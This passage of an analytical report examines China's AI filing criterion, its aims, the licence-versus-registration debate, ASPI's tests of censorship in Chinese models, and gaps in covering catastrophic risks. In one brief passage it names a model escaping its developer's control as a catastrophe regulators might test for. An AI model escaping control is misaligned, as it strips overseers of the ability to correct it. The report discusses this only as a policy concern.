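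Services can still face inspection after filing, and in 2026 police across the country inspected filed and registered models and services. The ministry's cybersecurity bureau found that most operators still concentrated on stopping models from giving wrong answers and had no verifiable control over how output and data were used. The bureau called filing "an admission procedure, not proof of safety" (备案是准入程序，不是安全证明). It also warned companies that inspectors may treat their written safety rules as evidence of mismanagement if they can't show they have carried them out.

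### One filing system since November 2026

On 9 November 2026 the CAC opened a single online system for filing generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain services, and shut down the separate algorithm and blockchain systems. The new system uses the web address of the old algorithm system, which opened on 1 March 2022 (China Justice Observer, *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System*, 2022).

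In its announcement, the CAC promised more standardized filing and easier online searches for companies and the public. It announced no change to the criterion, the documents or the deadlines, and did not mention the 2018 assessment, which has its own platform. Eleven days later, the CAC was still directing generative AI providers to their local offices, so the new website has probably not replaced offline testing and consultation.

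## What do analysts think the criterion is for, and does it pick out the right systems?

Analysts disagree about why regulators adopted the criterion, how much power it gives them, whether its vague wording is a fault, and whether it could help with the most severe risks of AI.

### The aims behind the criterion

Article 1 of the 2018 Provisions gives the official aims as national security, social order and the public interest. When the text came out in November 2018, David Bandurski, director of the China Media Project, argued that the "security risks" in the Provisions come from internet users themselves, and that the rules make the internet politically safer for the government and the Communist Party rather than for its users. He traced the rules to a fear that new means of communication could overwhelm the government and end its control of public opinion.

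Bandurski's best evidence is the list of triggers in Article 3, which requires a new assessment when technology or a jump in users changes a service's influence. For a decade, China's leaders had reacted to the effects of WeChat and the microblogging site Weibo only after they appeared. With these assessments, officials could prepare for such effects in advance.

The unsigned foreword to Rogier Creemers's DigiChina translation places the Provisions in a long line of CAC policies that began with a crackdown on social media in 2013. According to the foreword, the Chinese government's concept of cybersecurity covers the danger that online services will destabilize public opinion or help people mobilize.

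The stated aims fit both readings. China's 2015 National Security Law makes political security the foundation of national security work, and officials take political security to include the Party's leadership. But Bandurski draws his contrast too sharply, because Article 5 also requires providers to assess how they protect personal data and handle complaints, which helps users.

CSET's *Don't Assume China's AI Regulations Are Just a Power Play*, written after the CAC published its first algorithm summaries in August 2022, offers explanations other than a power play for the rules on recommendation algorithms. Many fields in the filing portal were optional, multiple-choice or limited to 500 characters, which is too little to reveal how a company's algorithm works. The rules may instead have signaled to companies which practices the government was likely to punish, and to local regulators what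 Beijing's priorities were. They may also have been a response to public demand, since 72% of young people in China wanted tighter regulation of the technology industry. These explanations are persuasive for the recommendation rules as a whole, which also protect consumers and workers, but less so for the criterion, which selects services only for their connection with public opinion and collective action.

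The behaviour of Chinese models gives some evidence of how companies understand their duties. For *The party's AI*, a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) tested how models describe politically sensitive images. They used 160 images on 12 topics, including the Tiananmen Square massacre and the Hong Kong protests, and added control groups of less sensitive pictures. They gave four Chinese and two American models the same prompt in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, and ran each test three times. Two of the Chinese models ran on more than one host, which helps separate what a model learned in training from filters the host adds.

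| Model and host | Share of sensitive images that received an answer |
|---|---|
| Qwen, on Alibaba's international cloud | Under 30% |
| Qwen, on a US host | 98% in English, 80% in Simplified Chinese, 65% in Traditional Chinese |
| GLM, on the Singapore-based host Z.AI | None for Party leaders or Uyghur protests; under 30% for five other topics |
| GLM, on a US host | Nearly all |
| ERNIE, DeepSeek, GPT-5 and Gemini | Nearly all |

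Some answers left out a great deal. In answers about pictures of Tiananmen, the Chinese models consistently avoided terms such as "crackdown", and ERNIE, GLM and Qwen tended to present the event as necessary for social stability. GPT-5 also hedged fairly often.

The control images bear most directly on social mobilization. In a group made up mainly of images of protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter demonstrations, Qwen answered only 85% of prompts on Alibaba's cloud but all of them on the US host. Alibaba's filter therefore seems to react to protest in general, not just to criticism of the Party. Ryan and colleagues also describe a set of test questions that Fudan University and a Chinese standards institute released in 2024 to accompany the national standard on generative AI. The test set classes a question about planning a peaceful demonstration as a violation of socialist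 values.

These results fit Bandurski's reading but do not prove it. The researchers could not use servers in mainland China, so they did not test the services that officials had examined. Other Chinese laws would require much of this censorship even without the criterion. And most of the 31 risks that the standard requires companies to test for are not political.

### Registration or licence

Bit Wise gives two opposite accounts of what happens when a service meets the criterion. Angela Huyue Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, wrote that many AI firms now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and no longer needed a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wrote that regulators treated registration more like licensing, because they would not accept a registration until they were satisfied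 with the model's safety.

Lawyers and legal scholars told Angela Zhang in December 2023 interviews that the requirements were easing. In August 2024, the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised further easing, saying the agency would improve the filing process for large models and reduce companies' costs.

For companies with their own models, however, what is known of the procedure supports Sheehan's view. When Bit Wise's interviews took place, several months after Angela Zhang's, officials were still testing models before launch and sending companies back to adjust them. The Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau calls filing an "admission procedure".

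Angela Zhang's description better fits apps that call a model already on file, which need only local registration. Registrations of such apps are growing quickly. In 2025 the CAC recorded 446 new filings and local offices recorded 330 new registrations, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC's later totals imply 497 filings and 520 registrations in the first ten months of 2026. But each registered app relies on a model that another company has put through testing, so officials still control which models reach the public.

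Chinese legal scholars have a parallel dispute about ordinary algorithm filing. Liu Tianlong (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, sorts their views into four groups:

- Filing is in substance a licence, because a company can't enter the market without it.
- It is an official confirmation that users and other companies can rely on.
- It is a notification, which officials must accept if the papers are in order.
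- It is a factual act of record-keeping, which changes nobody's rights but helps officials enforce the law later.

Liu, a graduate student at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, defends the record-keeping view. Liu argues that officials check only the form of the documents and that a licence would hold back new technology. But Liu also calls for strict review and approval in advance in the same article, which would be hard to distinguish from a licence.

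The CAC calls the procedure a filing, which keeps it, at least formally, outside China's Administrative Licensing Law. Under that law, a departmental rule cannot create a licence, and officials who refuse a licence must give reasons and explain how to appeal.

Pi and colleagues look instead at what the register does, and find that it controls access to the market because deploying an algorithm without a filing number is illegal. The legal claim is too strong for ordinary algorithm filing, which the rules allow up to ten working days after launch. The register also gives officials and researchers an overview of the industry. Each entry contains little, but thousands of them together show which companies are active, where they cluster and how fast generative AI has spread.

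Local governments also use the register for industrial policy. Shenzhen, for example, subsidizes successful filings, which gives companies a reason to file even when they doubt that they must. A city that pays for filings also has an interest in seeing its companies succeed, which is in tension with strict screening.

The British register in the same study has no such control. Central government bodies describe their own algorithms, nobody outside verifies the entries, and a body can use a tool that it hasn't registered. But Pi and colleagues studied how the two systems are meant to work, mainly from public documents. They could not observe how Chinese officials check submissions or whether those officials have the capacity to do it properly.

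*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) suggests why observers might reach different conclusions at different times. It describes China's AI policy as cycling between control and growth since 2017, depending on how China views its own technological and economic position. The Generative AI Measures shifted in this way while still in draft. Brussee, in *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China's Cyber Governance*, attributes that "drastic regulatory U-turn" to public consultation. Officials could likewise tighten or relax the filing process without changing the criterion's wording.

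### The argument over vagueness

Liu objects that the Algorithm Recommendation Provisions do not define the criterion, so companies may end up in disputes with regulators over whether they need to file.

Lawyers advise caution. In *企业如何正确认识算法备案？*, an article from the law firm Guantao, Wang Yuwei and Yang Xinru recommend reading the criterion broadly, so that any service that provides information to the public may meet it. This is sensible advice for a client, but if every company follows it, some will file unnecessarily, and officials will rarely have to explain which services fall outside the criterion.

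Vague wording also gives officials more discretion, which CSET suggests may be deliberate. Regulators who know they lack technical expertise may prefer a text broad enough to cover the clearest abuses, without intending to punish every breach. The same commentary lists the drawbacks as uncertainty, higher compliance costs, a risk of abuse by officials and conflicting interpretations in different places. Bit Wise found some of these problems in practice, since two companies could be treated differently a few months apart.

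Defenders reply that precise rules would soon be out of date. CSET compares the Chinese rules with a draft of the EU's AI Act, which required the training data of high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete". No developer could guarantee that for a very large dataset, so European regulators would also have had to choose which breaches to pursue. (EU legislators later softened the requirement with the words "to the best extent possible".)

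Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, defends China's approach in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), an opinion article in the state newspaper China Daily. Zhang argues that regulators keep pace with technology by responding to concrete problems, focusing on how people use AI and building each rule on earlier ones. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) reports a similar argument from the scholar Ding, who wants China to keep its adaptive, context-specific approach. Both arguments are about Chinese AI regulation in general, and neither addresses the wording of the criterion.

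The criterion's history partly supports its defenders, since regulators have extended it from forums to chatbots without redefining it. But regulators did so by interpreting it so broadly that few providers of public AI products can doubt they must file. The remaining uncertainty mostly affects companies that only supply other businesses or publish open weights.

Regulators can also write more precise rules, as they did for companion apps in 2026, even though that technology is changing quickly too. Liu suggests judging algorithms by their level of risk, their connection with the public interest, how well their developers can explain them and the company's own compliance. Some of these factors would also need definitions, since "connection with the public interest" is hardly clearer than "public opinion attributes".

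### Public reach and severe risks

Officials use their pre-launch access to models mainly to check content, but Bit Wise pointed out in 2024 that a licensing system could also become a powerful tool for governing more dangerous AI.

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) develop a similar idea in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, focusing on catastrophes on the scale of a major natural disaster, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. They think regulators could build on the existing pre-release assessments and the numerical thresholds in the national standard, although China's current measures mainly address harmful content and security problems.

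They recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make developers of the most advanced models adopt "frontier safety policies". In such a policy, a developer states in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for, what results would cross a threshold and what safeguards it would then apply. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a voluntary template for these policies in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that can lead a developer to restrict further development or release. One red line covers models that make harmful biological agents easier to obtain.

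Government bodies have also begun to address these dangers. The standards committee's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, see growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in the framework's September 2025 version. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute, evaluated fifteen code-generating models that year and rated two as high risk. Its concerns included how often non-professionals could get complete attack code from them. Chinese institutions can evidently run such tests, but the standard used for large-model filing does not require them.

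Adding the tests to large-model filing would still leave a gap, because the criterion depends on a service's connection with the public. If a company trained a model that could find serious flaws in power station software, and only its own staff used it, the Generative AI Measures would not apply, however dangerous the model was. An ethics review might still catch it. Even when a company plans a public launch, its staff may have used the model for months before officials test it. Open weights are another gap, since people who download them can remove the safeguards, and the developer may never have had to file.

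*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies a further weakness, giving China's rules a score of 3 for their reach over models and over output, but 0 for agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The score of 0 seems harsh, because officials included agents in their 2026 enforcement campaign, but an agent's power over other computer systems does not affect whether it meets the criterion.

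The criterion also covers many harmless products. Few of the services and apps that companies have filed or registered could plausibly help anyone cause a catastrophe, so testing them all for dangerous abilities would waste officials' time. Regulators would need another way to pick out the most advanced models.

The EU and California base their criteria on the computing power used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. A developer can calculate this figure before anyone uses the model. The Californian law also addresses risks from internal use.

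Computing power is only a rough guide to danger. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million hours of chip time to train its V3 model. A common way to estimate the computation used in training is to multiply six by the number of parameters active at each step (37 billion for V3) and by the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data (14.8 trillion). The result is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds, although V3 was one of the strongest open models when it came out in December 2024. But DeepSeek's public chatbot clearly meets the Chinese criterion in practice. Regulators can combine the two approaches. The EU, for example, lets officials designate a model below the threshold and consider how many users it has.

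Some Chinese scholars have proposed selecting systems for oversight by importance or risk. Liu cites a scholars' draft of an AI law from March 2024 that would require providers to file after officials designated their systems as "critical AI". A separate model law, whose drafting was led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would require licences for high-risk AI activities, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

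Either proposal would require officials to judge a danger before it had caused harm. Zhang Linghan, however, praises Chinese regulators for responding to observable risks instead of hypothetical ones. That approach works reasonably well for misleading content, which regulators can remove and learn from, but it is much riskier for catastrophes. The University of Cologne's *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang* summarizes Angela Zhang's warning that by the time top policymakers see the full harm from AI, it could be too late to reverse it.
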